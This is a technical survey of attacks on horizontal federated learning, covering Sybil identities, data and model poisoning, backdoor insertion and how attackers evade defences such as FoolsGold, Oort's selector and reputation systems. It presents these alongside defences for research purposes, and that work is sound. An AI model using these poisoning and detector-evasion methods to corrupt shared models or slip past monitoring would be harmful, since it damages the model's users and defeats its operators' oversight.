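# Where malicious participants can act in a training round of horizontal federated learning

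## A training round in horizontal federated learning and what a malicious participant controls

In horizontal federated learning, many participants train one shared machine learning model while each keeps its own data. A participant may be a phone, a sensor, a bank or a hospital. A central server sends out the model, and the participants train it on their own records and send back changes to the model instead of the records. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method for phones and tablets, whose photographs and typed text are good training data but often too private or too large to collect. According to *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), Google uses the method for next-word prediction in the Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and the bank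 WeBank for predicting credit risk.

*Federated Machine Learning* (2019) defines horizontal federated learning as the case where participants' datasets share the same features but contain different samples. For example, several hospitals training a model to diagnose a rare disease would each have their own patients, but all would record age, symptoms and the results of the same tests. In vertical federated learning, the participants hold different fields about the same people. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bank and a telecom operator in the same city.

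The server cannot inspect the records because they stay at the hospitals. A hospital might enter false diagnoses, or skip the training and send back invented numbers. Either way, the server receives a long list of changes to the model's parameters, as it does from every other hospital.

### One round of federated averaging

Most systems are based on federated averaging, the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues. Let N be the number of participants in the federation and w the current global model, which is the list of its parameters (199,210 of them in the smallest digit-recognition network that McMahan and colleagues trained). Training runs in rounds of five steps each.

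1. Peer selection. The server picks n of the N participants. A phone typically volunteers only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi, so that training does not get in its owner's way. Of the n participants in the round, f are malicious, and the server does not know f.
2. Model broadcast. Each of the n participants downloads w, along with a training program.
3. Local training. Participant i starts from w and runs stochastic gradient descent on its own data. It takes a small batch of examples, computes how each parameter should shift to reduce the model's error on them, shifts the parameters a little in that direction, and moves on to the next batch. After a fixed number of passes over the data (epochs) it has a local model, w_i.
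4. Upload. The participant sends its update, g_i = w_i − w, and its sample count n_i, the number of examples it declares that it trained on.
5. Aggregation. The server combines the n updates into one change to w. The function it uses for this is the aggregation rule.

Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, describe the same cycle, though they fold the upload into aggregation and count the change to w as a step of its own. In federated averaging the aggregation rule is a weighted mean:

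w_new = w + η · (Σ n_i g_i) / (Σ n_i)

Both sums run over the n participants in the round. The server uses the server learning rate η to scale the step.

For example, three hospitals with 600, 300 and 100 records might send updates of +0.1, +0.2 and −0.4 for one parameter. Their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so with η = 1 the parameter moves by 0.06 + 0.06 − 0.04 = +0.08. Without the smallest hospital, it would have moved by about +0.13. The formula doesn't limit the size of an update. If the smallest hospital had sent −4 instead of −0.4, the parameter would have moved by −0.28, even though the two hospitals with 90% of the data sent positive updates.

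McMahan and colleagues wrote the rule as an average of the local models, not of the updates. When η = 1, averaging the w_i gives the same result as adding the average g_i to w, because the weights add up to one. *FDA-Opt* (2025) describes plain federated averaging as a server step with a learning rate of 1. *Adaptive Federated Optimization* (2020) keeps η separate from the participants' local learning rate and treats the averaged update as if it were a gradient, so that the server can run a more elaborate optimiser on it.

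To test parameter averaging, McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognisers on separate sets of 600 images each. The average was a bad model when the two started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it had a significantly lower loss on the full training set than either model alone. This is why all participants in a round start from the same parameters, w, and why an update can be interpreted only relative to that w.

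Once a participant is in a round, it can affect the global model only through what it uploads, which is mainly its update but also the count n_i. The server weights each update by this count and has no data to check it against. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) treats the poisoned update as the adversary's only means of attack, but Xie, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning*, also describe attacks on n_i.

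### Who takes part, and how their data differ

A cross-device federation consists of thousands to billions of consumer devices, and the server uses a small fraction of them in any one round. Avent and colleagues give typical figures of 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds. They expect a given device to take part in training a model about once, if at all, and they expect 5% or more of the devices in a round to drop out before it ends.

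Google trained a Japanese-language model for its Gboard keyboard over 38 days, in 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones each, according to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). About 35.5 million phones were available at some point, and 8.5 million of them contributed. The rounds had 19.5 million places in total, so each contributing phone took part a little more than twice on average.

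A cross-silo federation consists of two to about a hundred organisations. Normally all of them take part in every round, so n = N. One malicious hospital among ten of equal size therefore has a tenth of the weight in every round. Avent and colleagues conclude that an adversary with a single participant may be insignificant in a cross-device federation and have enormous impact in a cross-silo one. Shejwalkar and colleagues are less worried about cross-silo federations, because contracts bind the organisations and professionals maintain their software. The two views are compatible, since the first concerns how much a malicious organisation could do and the second concerns how likely one is to take part.

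Google has begun to move away from this kind of round. In the system Daly and colleagues describe, phones encrypt their training examples and upload them once, and a program inside secure server hardware then runs all the rounds by itself. A phone doesn't compute g_i, so it has no update to forge, although it could still supply false examples. Daly and colleagues measured privacy, coverage and typing quality, but not resistance to poisoning. Research on attacks deals almost entirely with the older design, in which participants do the training.

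Participants' data are rarely alike, whatever the size of the federation. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) across participants if each local dataset resembles a random draw from the whole pool. The model's error on one participant's records is then, on average, the same as its error on everyone's. McMahan and colleagues use "non-IID" for data where this does not hold and one participant's data may be an arbitrarily bad guide to the rest.

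There are many ways to be non-IID, and Avent and colleagues sort them by what varies:

- The inputs can differ. People who write the same words write them with different slants and stroke widths.
- The frequency of the labels can differ. Kangaroos turn up in photographs from Australia or from zoos and hardly anywhere else.
- The same label can look different from place to place, as houses do around the world.
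- The same input can deserve different labels, since people differ in the next word they want from a keyboard.
- Some participants simply have far more data than others.

Real federations probably mix all of these, but most experiments imitate only uneven label frequencies, by splitting an existing dataset according to its labels.

This variety makes malicious updates harder to detect. An honest children's hospital in a federation of general hospitals will send updates that point away from everyone else's, and so may a malicious hospital. The server therefore cannot treat an unusual update as proof of malice. This is the central difficulty for robust aggregation, the family of aggregation rules that aim to limit the effect of a minority of arbitrary updates.

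### What the adversary wants, knows and controls

A malicious participant is one that departs from the protocol to change the global model. *CARVY-FL* (2026) distinguishes genuine participants that an adversary has compromised from fake ones that it has injected. An adversary can compromise a participant by, for instance, getting malware onto a phone or into a hospital's server. A compromised participant brings real data and an established place in the federation. *XFED* (2026) notes that an adversary can run large numbers of fake participants in emulators or virtual machines without breaking into anyone's device, but that this is much harder if the federation verifies its participants. Several accounts controlled by one adversary are called Sybil identities.

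Adversaries differ first in their goals. An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs; in the hospital example, diagnoses get worse for every patient. A targeted attack in the narrow sense makes the model fail on particular inputs or on one class of them, such as a single diagnosis, without affecting the rest. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs with a feature the attacker chose. The feature can be artificial, like a small mark in the corner of a scan, or natural, as in an example from Avent and colleagues where the model labels every green car a bird. The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of the attacker's chosen inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wants.

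Terminology varies. Avent and colleagues use "targeted attack" and "backdoor attack" as synonyms, and they warn that the distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks can blur. If the feature that triggers a targeted attack is present in every test input, the attack is in effect untargeted.

Researchers disagree somewhat about which goal is more worrying. *CARVY-FL* treats backdoors as the graver threat because accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changes, which gives the operator little to notice. Shejwalkar and colleagues put untargeted attacks first because they affect every user and can also go unnoticed. In their example, a handwriting model that would reach 85% accuracy without interference reaches 78% to 82% under attack. An operator who has never seen the 85% will assume the lower figure is the best the model can do.

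The adversary's knowledge of the model depends mostly on whether it can read the memory of a participant that the server selects. If it can, it has the full model w. In a cross-device federation, that copy is soon out of date, so the adversary needs a large pool of devices to see the current model in most rounds. In a cross-silo federation, a single organisation sees the current model every round. *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp, 2025) points out that these intermediate models can help malicious participants design more sophisticated attacks. An adversary without such access learns almost nothing about w, even if it has a phone, because the model that serves the keyboard's user is different from the one in training.

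It also matters whether the adversary knows the aggregation rule and what the honest participants send. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the adversary knows the rule, which is the cautious assumption for a defender, while *XFED* studies attacks that work without it. Reading the honest participants' data or updates directly would require breaking into their devices too, which Shejwalkar and colleagues rule out as impractical. The adversary can still estimate a typical honest update by training honestly on the data of the participants it controls, but the accuracy of this estimate depends on how non-IID the federation is.

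The most important division, though, is by what the adversary controls. In the phone software that *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes, an app stores local examples, and a separate runtime receives the server's plan, fetches the examples the plan calls for, computes the update and reports it. An adversary who can reach only the stored examples is limited to data poisoning. This adversary corrupts the training data, and the prescribed code then runs on it as usual. The adversary in *PCDM* (2026), for example, builds a poisoned dataset with a generative model but cannot interfere with the training process.

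An adversary who controls the runtime can carry out model poisoning. *FedGrad* (2023) assumes an attacker who controls the local data and the whole training procedure, including the number of epochs, and who can modify the finished update before sending it. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) also gives the attacker control of the local learning rate, which the attacker can tune so that the local model fits the backdoor examples as closely as possible. At the extreme, the attacker skips training and sets g_i directly.

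Model poisoning can do everything that data poisoning can, since corrupt data affect training only through the update they produce, but the reverse is not true. Shejwalkar and colleagues explain why with the function max(x, y), a common building block in neural networks. Its gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, so no choice of training examples will make the prescribed code produce a gradient of 7. An attacker who controls the software can set the gradient to 7 directly. Avent and colleagues conjectured that model poisoning is provably stronger, but they knew of no formal proof and considered the size of the gap in practice an open question.

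But tampering with the examples on a phone is much easier than breaking into its operating system, and Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that an adversary can tamper with data on ten times as many devices as it can break into. In their classification, an adversary may poison data or updates, may or may not see w, and may act once or adapt from round to round. They consider only two of the eight combinations practical. In the first, the adversary corrupts data once, before training, and never sees the model. In the second, it controls the software, sees w whenever the server selects one of its participants, and adapts its updates accordingly. They exclude the mixed cases because, they argue, an adversary who can read w has already broken into the device and would not settle for poisoning data, while one who cannot read w has nothing to adapt to.

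The reasoning is sound for phones but seems less so for organisations, where an employee might well be able to read the model and edit the records without being able to change the training software. Some published attacks also assume this level of access. Xie and colleagues, for example, describe PoisonGAN, which uses the received global model to generate poisoned training images.

Malicious participants can also collude. They may coordinate their updates within one round, or share what they learned in earlier rounds with others the server selects later.

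The rest of this report assumes that the server is honest unless stated otherwise. This follows work on poisoning, which trusts the server but not the participants. The reverse assumption is common in work on privacy. *Federated Machine Learning* gives the typical security definition of a horizontal system as honest participants and a server that follows the protocol but is curious about their data. A malicious server would have little use for poisoned updates anyway, since it holds w and could alter it directly. Shejwalkar and colleagues similarly argue that an insider at an app company who could control a double-digit percentage of its users' devices could probably control the server as well.

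Some federations use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. Google used it in the older Gboard system. It protects participants from a curious server, but it also hides a malicious participant's individual update from an honest one. The table shows the position of the server and the malicious participant at each step.

| Step | What the participant receives | What a malicious participant can choose | What the server can observe |
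|---|---|---|---|
| Peer selection | A place in the round, or none | When to volunteer and what to declare about itself; the adversary behind it also chooses how many identities to enter | Who checks in, and any proof of genuineness the federation demands |
| Model broadcast | The global model w and the training program | With control of the software: to read w, keep it and share it with colluders | That the participant downloaded w, but not what it does with it |
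| Local training | Nothing further from the server | With access to data only: the examples and their labels. With control of the software: also the training objective, learning rate and number of epochs | Nothing directly |
| Upload | At most a confirmation | With control of the software: g_i, n_i, and whether to report at all. With access to data only: no direct choice, since the prescribed code computes and sends both | Each g_i and n_i; under secure aggregation, only the sum of the updates |
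| Aggregation | Nothing, until the server selects it again and sends it the new w | Nothing, since the server applies the rule | The combined change, the new w, and its accuracy on whatever test data the server has |

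## Peer selection: how a malicious participant gets into a round

An adversary can affect a round only if the server selects at least one of its participants. In federated averaging, the server draws n of the N participants uniformly at random, so each is selected with probability n/N. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Németh, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) takes this formula as the starting point for all other selection methods. If a share p of the federation is malicious and the federation is much larger than the round, the round contains pn malicious participants on average, and the probability that it contains at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

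If 0.1% of the federation is malicious, a round of n = 1,000 participants includes one malicious participant on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If 0.01% is malicious, the chance falls to about 9.5%, but over the 3,000 rounds of a training run like Gboard's, the adversary would still be present in about 285 rounds.

The malicious share of a round varies more by chance when the round is small. Wan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Shielding Federated Learning*, use the example of a federation with 50 participants, 15 of them malicious, and 10 places per round. A round includes three malicious participants on average, but in about one round in eight they take at least half of the places. Most robust aggregation rules need an honest majority among the updates they combine, so they can fail in some rounds even when most participants in the federation are honest.

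In a cross-silo federation where every member trains in every round, all that matters is who becomes a member.

An adversary can improve its odds of being selected by registering more identities, by being available for more of the time than honest participants, or, if the server selects on some measurement, by reporting a false value.

### Sybil identities and device attestation

An adversary that adds m fake participants to N honest ones controls m/(N + m) of the participants. It would need about 111,000 fake accounts to control 10% of a federation with a million honest phones, but only ten fake participants to control half of a consortium with ten honest hospitals.

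Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, point out that one machine can emulate many phones, which makes fake participants cheap to create. They found that poisoning studies of compromised devices typically assume that less than 1% of participants are malicious, while studies of fake devices assume more than 10%. Both assumptions can be right, but for different systems. According to Mozaffari and colleagues, Gboard and Siri have protections that keep out large numbers of fakes, while apps built on third-party federated learning software may not.

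They also propose combining the two. The adversary compromises a few real devices, trains a generative model on their data, and uses the generated examples to make the updates of many fake participants more effective. Attacks using fake participants with no data, such as MPAF and PoisonedFL, rely on pushing the model in the same direction round after round, so they belong in the discussion of repeated rounds.

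*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* describes the protection in Google's older system. A phone that is ready to train checks in with the server. The server takes as many phones as it needs and tells the others when to try again. Phones take part anonymously, so the server can't check who owns them. It relies on Android's remote attestation, in which the phone supplies signed evidence that the device and the app are genuine. An emulator or a modified app should fail this check, so an attacker would need a real phone, rather than a virtual machine, for each Sybil identity.

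Attestation covers the device and its software but not the data. Google's engineers acknowledged that someone could still steer a model with a farm of unmodified phones and left that problem open. Such an adversary could poison data but not updates.

A federation can also limit how many new participants join per round, an option that *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) lists alongside identity management on a blockchain. This slows mass registration, but an adversary can register early and wait.

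### Detecting Sybils by the similarity of their updates

If Sybil identities get in, the server can try to recognise them by what they send. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, first showed how few an adversary may need. They gave ten honest participants one handwritten digit each, so only one of them held 1s. They then added malicious participants whose data consisted of 1s labelled as 7s. One malicious participant caused the final model to classify 35.9% of 1s as 7s. Two raised this to 96.2%, while accuracy on the other nine digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%. The attack succeeded because the data was split so extremely that two attackers outweighed the only honest participant with correctly labelled 1s. Where hundreds of participants hold 1s, an adversary would need correspondingly more identities.

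Their defence, FoolsGold, relies on the fact that Sybils working towards the same goal tend to send similar updates, while honest participants with different data do not. It works as follows:

1. The server adds up all the updates that each participant has sent so far. Two Sybils may differ in any one round because they train on different random batches, but these differences tend to cancel out in the sum.
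2. For each pair of participants, the server computes the cosine similarity of the two sums. This is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Length has no effect, so an attacker can't hide by scaling its updates.
3. The server finds each participant's highest similarity to any other and subtracts it from 1 to get a weight. It then rescales the weights so that the most distinctive participant keeps full influence.
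4. A final function pushes low weights to 0 and high ones to 1. Otherwise hundreds of Sybils with a little weight each could still win together.

An honest participant may happen to resemble a Sybil, but that Sybil usually resembles another Sybil more closely. Before step 3, the server therefore reduces a participant's similarity to any other participant that has a closer match elsewhere.

FoolsGold doesn't need an honest majority. In the largest test, 990 Sybils attacked ten honest participants and failed. More Sybils make detection easier because each one's update has more near-copies. FoolsGold did worst against a single malicious participant, whose update has no near-copies. Fung and colleagues recommend combining FoolsGold with a rule that removes a small number of outliers.

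The weakness is that the adversary decides how similar its updates are. Suppose two Sybils both want to send the update a. One sends a + z and the other a − z, where z is random noise perpendicular to a and equal to it in length. The cosine similarity of the two updates is (|a|² − |z|²) / (|a|² + |z|²) = 0, so they look unrelated. But their sum is 2a, so the global model moves as the adversary wanted. If each Sybil keeps its own noise from round to round, the two Sybils' accumulated updates look unrelated too.

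When Fung and colleagues tried a version of this attack on digit recognition, it succeeded if the server compared all parameters. Many parameters correspond to the black border of the image and don't affect the model or the attack, so the attacker can add noise to them without weakening the attack. Comparing only the most influential 10% of parameters brought the attack success rate close to zero. A more careful adversary can monitor how similar its own Sybils are and send poisoned updates only while that similarity is low. This requires more identities, at least ten per opposing honest participant at the strictest threshold Fung and colleagues considered, but with enough Sybils it defeats the defence.

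FoolsGold also needs each participant's individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Its update history helps little in a cross-device federation where most phones take part once or twice.

### Admission by verified identity

Hospitals, unlike phones, are licensed, so a federation of hospitals can verify its members' identities with an authority. In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) tested whether checking identities works better than judging updates by their content.

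In this design, a licensing board or health ministry checks a hospital's documents and issues it a signed credential. In each round, the hospital records a digital fingerprint of its update in a blockchain registry, which accepts entries only from hospitals with a valid credential. The server then uses only updates whose fingerprints are in the registry.

The experiment divided 546,028 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a database of real hospital records, among ten simulated hospitals so that the share of patients who died ranged from 0.11% to 10.5%. The hospitals trained a model over 50 rounds to predict death in hospital. From round 10, an adversary added 2, 5, 10 or 15 Sybils, which made up 17% to 60% of participants. The model was evaluated by AUC, the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

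In the most realistic attack, the Sybils trained on real records with inverted outcomes. The table shows the average AUC after 50 rounds.

| Defence | 5 Sybils (33%) | 10 Sybils (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (federated averaging) | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Median of each parameter | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| Trimmed mean (drops the extreme values of each parameter) | 0.879 | 0.191 |
| Krum (keeps the one update closest to its neighbours) | 0.889 | 0.113 |
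| Norm clipping (shortens long updates) | 0.737 | 0.202 |
| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Identity gate, then federated averaging | 0.872 | 0.873 |

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum resisted the attack while the Sybils were a minority, but failed when they reached half. Tertulino and colleagues gave these rules the number of Sybils, however, which a real server would not know. Norm clipping barely helped at either proportion of Sybils, because ordinary training on inverted labels produces updates with no larger norms than honest ones.

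FoolsGold did best here only because these Sybils shared one objective and so sent similar updates. In another attack, each Sybil added its own noise to a shared random vector and sent the result. At the highest noise level, five Sybils were enough to reduce the AUC under FoolsGold to 0.464. The honest hospitals' updates reflected the same clinical patterns, so they were now more alike than the Sybils' updates. FoolsGold therefore penalised the hospitals instead, and by round 26 the Sybils had all of the weight.

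No single noise level defeated every defence. With ten Sybils, identical vectors defeated Krum, a little noise defeated the median but not Krum or FoolsGold, and a lot of noise defeated FoolsGold but not Krum. An adversary that knows which defence the server uses can choose a noise level that defeats it.

The identity gate rejected all 15,785 submissions that Sybils made during training, and the AUC stayed at about 0.87 at every Sybil share up to 60%. This follows from the design, since the gate ignores content and the Sybils had no credentials, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software enforces the rule. With the gate, an adversary has to deceive or corrupt the credential issuer to get another identity instead of just creating another account, so Sybils could still get in if the issuer is careless.

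The gate didn't protect against a hospital that had a credential. When the largest hospital inverted its own outcomes, the average AUC over three runs fell from 0.872 to 0.746, mostly because one run fell to 0.480. When the two largest did this, two of the three runs ended near 0.2. Federated averaging gives the largest hospitals the most weight, so they were the most damaging insiders. Taking the median of the admitted updates gave an AUC of about 0.89 against one or two insiders, and also against up to 15 Sybils. The median could handle the malicious participants who remained because the gate kept the Sybils from becoming a majority.

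I expect the division of labour between the gate and the median to carry over to real consortia more reliably than the exact figures, which come from three to five runs on one hospital system's records. The insiders were also unsophisticated, in that they didn't target particular patients or lie about their sample counts.

Tertulino and colleagues note that a server checking ordinary digital certificates would exclude Sybils as well as the blockchain does, with negligible overhead. The blockchain registry is useful if the hospitals don't trust one operator to decide whom to admit, because every member can audit it.

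### Being available more often

The server can select only from available participants. An honest phone meets the conditions for training during only part of the day, but an adversary can keep its devices eligible at all times.

Suppose honest phones qualify for three hours a day on average, malicious ones qualify for all 24, and the server draws uniformly from the available devices. A malicious device is then eight times as likely as an honest one to be in the pool. If 0.01% of the federation is malicious, malicious devices make up about 0.08% of the pool on average. The chance of at least one being in a round of 1,000 is then about 55%, compared with 10% if all devices were equally available. The advantage would be greatest during the day, when few honest phones are charging. Tolpegin and colleagues measured how the availability of malicious participants affects a poisoned model, in an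 experiment described under local training.

The obvious remedy is to limit how often one device may take part, but the server can enforce this only if it can recognise returning devices, which is difficult when they take part anonymously.

### Misreporting to the selector

Uniform selection is simple, but it slows training because it often picks devices that are slow or whose data does little to improve the model. Many newer methods therefore ask each participant for a value, such as its expected training time, and use it to decide whom to select. Németh and colleagues warn that this creates a new vulnerability, because malicious participants can make themselves look more attractive. In FedCS, one of the methods they describe, each participant estimates its training time and the server excludes those above a threshold, so a malicious participant can avoid exclusion by giving a low estimate.

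The best-documented case is Oort, a selector that Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Oort*, built to shorten training. It reached a target accuracy 1.2 to 14.1 times as fast as random selection in their tests, so operators have a good reason to want something like it. Oort scores each participant i by

U_i = |B_i| · √( (1/|B_i|) · Σ Loss(k)² ) · (T/t_i)^α

B_i is the participant's set of training examples, |B_i| is the number of examples in it, and Loss(k) is the model's error on example k. T is the round length the developer prefers, and t_i is the time the participant needs. The last factor applies only to participants that need longer than T. With α = 2, the value used in the experiments, a participant that takes twice the preferred time has its score divided by four.

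The idea is that the model learns most from examples on which it does badly. Ideally, the server would use the gradient of each example, but that would take an extra pass over the data, whereas training already produces the losses. A participant with 100 examples and a loss of 2 on each scores 200. If it claims a loss of 10, it scores 1,000. Claiming more examples also raises the score in proportion (a false count also affects the aggregation weights, which the upload step covers). The server can measure a participant's response time itself, as Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lotto*, but it relies on the participant to report the loss truthfully.

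A data poisoner gets a high score even when it reports its loss honestly, because the current model will do badly on examples with false labels.

Lai and colleagues anticipated that participants might report arbitrarily high losses, so they included three safeguards in Oort. It clips scores at a ceiling, for instance the 95th percentile of all scores, so a reported loss of a million gives no higher a score than one just large enough to reach the ceiling. It then draws at random from a pool of high-scoring participants, with probabilities proportional to their scores. If the ceiling is twice the average score in the pool, a participant that lies to reach it is about twice as likely to be drawn as an average member, but isn't guaranteed a place. Finally, Oort stops favouring a participant after selecting it a certain number of times, ten in the experiments.

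The cap applies to each identity separately, so an adversary can weaken it with Sybils, replacing an identity that has reached the cap with a new one if registration is easy. Oort also reserves places for participants it has never tried, since it can't score them otherwise. In the experiments, these made up 90% of the places at the start and never less than about 20%. Oort prioritizes newcomers with fast devices, and it may infer speed from the device model, which a fake participant could misstate.

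Oort still beat random selection when Lai and colleagues gave some participants false labels, falsified part of everyone's labels, or added heavy random noise to the reported scores. None of these tests included participants who chose their reports in order to be selected, so Oort's safeguards remain largely untested against this kind of adversary, which they were partly meant to stop.

*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) describes a selector without such safeguards. The server first picks a larger group of candidates, asks for their losses, and takes those with the highest, so any candidate that reports a large enough loss gets a place. The server also averages the reported losses to judge the previous round, and returns to an earlier checkpoint if the average has risen too much. Unless the server bounds the reports, a single very large loss could presumably make it discard a good round.

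Another approach relies less on the measurements. Jiang and colleagues have the server exclude only a small fraction of participants with the worst values and then select at random from the rest. If it excludes 10%, the malicious share of the remaining pool rises by a factor of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11, even if everyone excluded is honest. A participant can avoid exclusion by lying, but it can't gain priority over the others who remain. In their experiments, training reached its target accuracy about as quickly as with the original selectors, and their protocol lengthened rounds by less than 10%.

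### Selection by reputation

A server that detects malicious updates can stop inviting the participants who sent them. *Shielding Federated Learning* has the server count how often it has judged a participant's updates benign (B) and malicious (M), with both counts starting at 1. In each round, the server draws the participant's selection probability from a Beta(B, M) distribution, whose mean is B/(B + M). A new participant has an average probability of 0.5. That average rises to 11/12 after ten benign verdicts and falls to 1/12 after ten malicious ones. Because the draw is random, participants with short records still get chances to prove themselves.

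Keeping malicious participants out of a round helps more than detecting them and discarding their updates. In the example with 15 malicious participants out of 50, a server that selected at random and discarded every malicious update ended with about 5% lower accuracy than one that selected only honest participants, because the malicious participants took places that honest ones could have filled. But both servers could identify every malicious participant perfectly, so the example shows the most that reputation could achieve.

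An adversary can exploit a reputation system by behaving well at first. After 40 benign verdicts and then ten malicious ones, a participant still has an average selection probability of 41/52, or 79%. Wan, Lu and colleagues (2023) counter this in *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* with a second record, which covers only the last ten rounds in which the participant took part. The server uses whichever record is worse. With the same starting counts, the participant's average selection probability would drop to 1/12, or 8%. The adversary can respond by alternating between good and bad behaviour, a tactic that belongs in the discussion of repeated rounds.

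Reputation can be no more reliable than the detector it is based on, and it also depends on new identities being hard to obtain. Under the first scheme, an adversary with an average probability of 1/12 would do better to abandon the account and rejoin as a newcomer, with a probability of 1/2. The second scheme has all participants train in the first ten rounds, which is feasible for 50 organisations but not for millions of phones.

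### When the server biases the selection

A malicious server can shape the model without changing any update. *DIST-FL* (2026) considers an attacker who controls the machine hosting the secure hardware enclave that aggregates updates. The attacker can't alter the computation inside the enclave but can decide which updates reach it. In one example, only 25 of 100 participants hold pictures of trucks. The attacker picks each round's 50 participants from the other 75, and the model becomes poor at recognising trucks.

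A server can also fill a round with its accomplices, usually to spy on another participant. Jiang and colleagues note that even if 99% of 100,000 participants are honest, the remaining 1,000 are more than enough to fill a round of a few hundred. *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Thai and colleagues, 2022) describes a server that selects one victim along with participants it controls. Even under secure aggregation, the server can subtract the updates it already knows from the sum to get the victim's.

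The defence is to make selection random in a way that participants can check. In each round, every participant applies a verifiable random function to that round's public random value, using its own secret key. The function produces a number that nobody else can predict and a proof that the number is correct. The number determines whether the participant is in the round, and others can check the proof with the participant's public key.

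If selection depends only on the registered keys and the round number, colluders can wait until everyone else has registered and then try keys until they find ones that get them selected often. Nguyen and colleagues prevent this by taking fresh randomness from a blockchain in each round. Jiang and colleagues have a separate key authority generate the keys, so participants can't choose their own.

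Both protocols are designed to keep the malicious share of a round close to the malicious share of the whole federation. They do not lower the federation's malicious share, so an adversary that has registered enough Sybils will still get them into the round through fair draws.

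## Model broadcast: what the received model reveals, and who can alter it

At this step, an ordinary participant only reads the global model w, but a malicious one can use it to make its later update more effective. An adversary has to control the server, an intermediate machine or the network to alter the broadcast. In a federation without a server, any participant can alter it.

### Inferring the other participants' updates

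A participant that receives the model in two successive rounds can subtract the older version from the newer one. Under federated averaging with η = 1, the difference is the weighted average of the first round's updates. Melis, Song and colleagues (*Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, 2018) point out that the participant can also subtract its own contribution, which leaves the combined update of all the other participants.

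A malicious participant can calculate the other participants' average update from the change in the model and its own update. Suppose ten equally weighted participants take part in a round and one parameter rises by 0.8. The ten updates for that parameter then add up to +8. If the malicious participant sent −1.0, the other nine add up to +9 and average +1.0. In general, if Δ is the change in the model, g the participant's own update and a its share of the total weight, the others' average is (Δ − a·g) / (1 − a). Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this calculation, because the model that the server sends out includes the average of all the updates.

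Melis and colleagues used the calculation to learn about other participants' training data. A model that processes words or places has a separate set of parameters for each word or place, and a training step changes only the sets for those in the current batch. The changes therefore reveal which words or places the others trained on. In a test with two participants and location records from New York, the adversary guessed that a record was in the other's data if all its locations appeared in one batch. It was right 99% of the time with batches of 100 records and 62% of the time with batches of 2,000. The two exchanged updates after every batch, which reveals more than federated averaging does. The adversary in *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) also manipulates its own updates to make others' data easier to reconstruct, and rejoins under a new identity if the server excludes it.

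The calculation is exact only if the server takes an average and the participant knows η and its own share of the weight. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) writes the server's step in general form, as a learning rate times the output of an aggregation rule. A participant that compares two successive models learns only that output. If the server takes the median of each parameter, a rise of 0.8 means the median update was +0.8, but the average of the other participants' updates could be quite different, and the participant can only estimate it. Krum keeps only one update, so the difference between the two models is one participant's complete update.

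A participant that misses rounds also has to estimate what the others will contribute next. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) takes the total change since the participant's last round, subtracts the participant's own contribution and divides by the number of rounds. Suppose the participant trains in round 10 and returns in round 15, and a parameter has risen by 2.9 in between. Its own update of −1.0 had a tenth of the weight and contributed −0.1, so the others contributed +3.0, or +0.6 per round. If their contributions shrank steadily from +1.0 to +0.2, however, +0.6 is a poor forecast for round 15.

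Bhagoji and colleagues measured how much such an estimate helps a single attacker that wants the model to misclassify one chosen example. In round 2, the estimate raised the global model's confidence in the wrong label from 0.63 to 0.82. It helped a stealthier version of the attack more, raising confidence in round 3 from 0.34 to 0.89. By round 4, both versions had nearly succeeded without any estimate, so the estimate mainly sped up the attack. It helped when the attacker started local training from the predicted model, but subtracting the prediction from the finished update made the attack less successful. The participants' data were IID, which probably made the others' updates easier to predict than in a real federation.

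*Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020) argues that the estimate improves as training converges, because updates become small and change little between rounds. This is most plausible in a cross-silo federation, since a phone that takes part only once in a cross-device federation never receives a second model to compare. Attacks that craft updates from such estimates belong under the upload step, and PoisonedFL, which uses past global models, belongs in the discussion of repeated rounds.

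### Checking whether an earlier attack worked

A participant can run each model it receives on its own test inputs. If it tried to insert a backdoor earlier, it can measure the attack success rate to see whether the backdoor survived. It can then train honestly while the backdoor persists and poison again only when the success rate drops, so that it sends fewer suspicious updates.

*Covert Channel Attack to Federated Learning Systems* (Costa, Pinelli and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker that wants the model to give a particular label to one image. Each time the server selects the attacker, it classifies the image with the current model and adds poisoned examples to its training data only if the model doesn't give that label.

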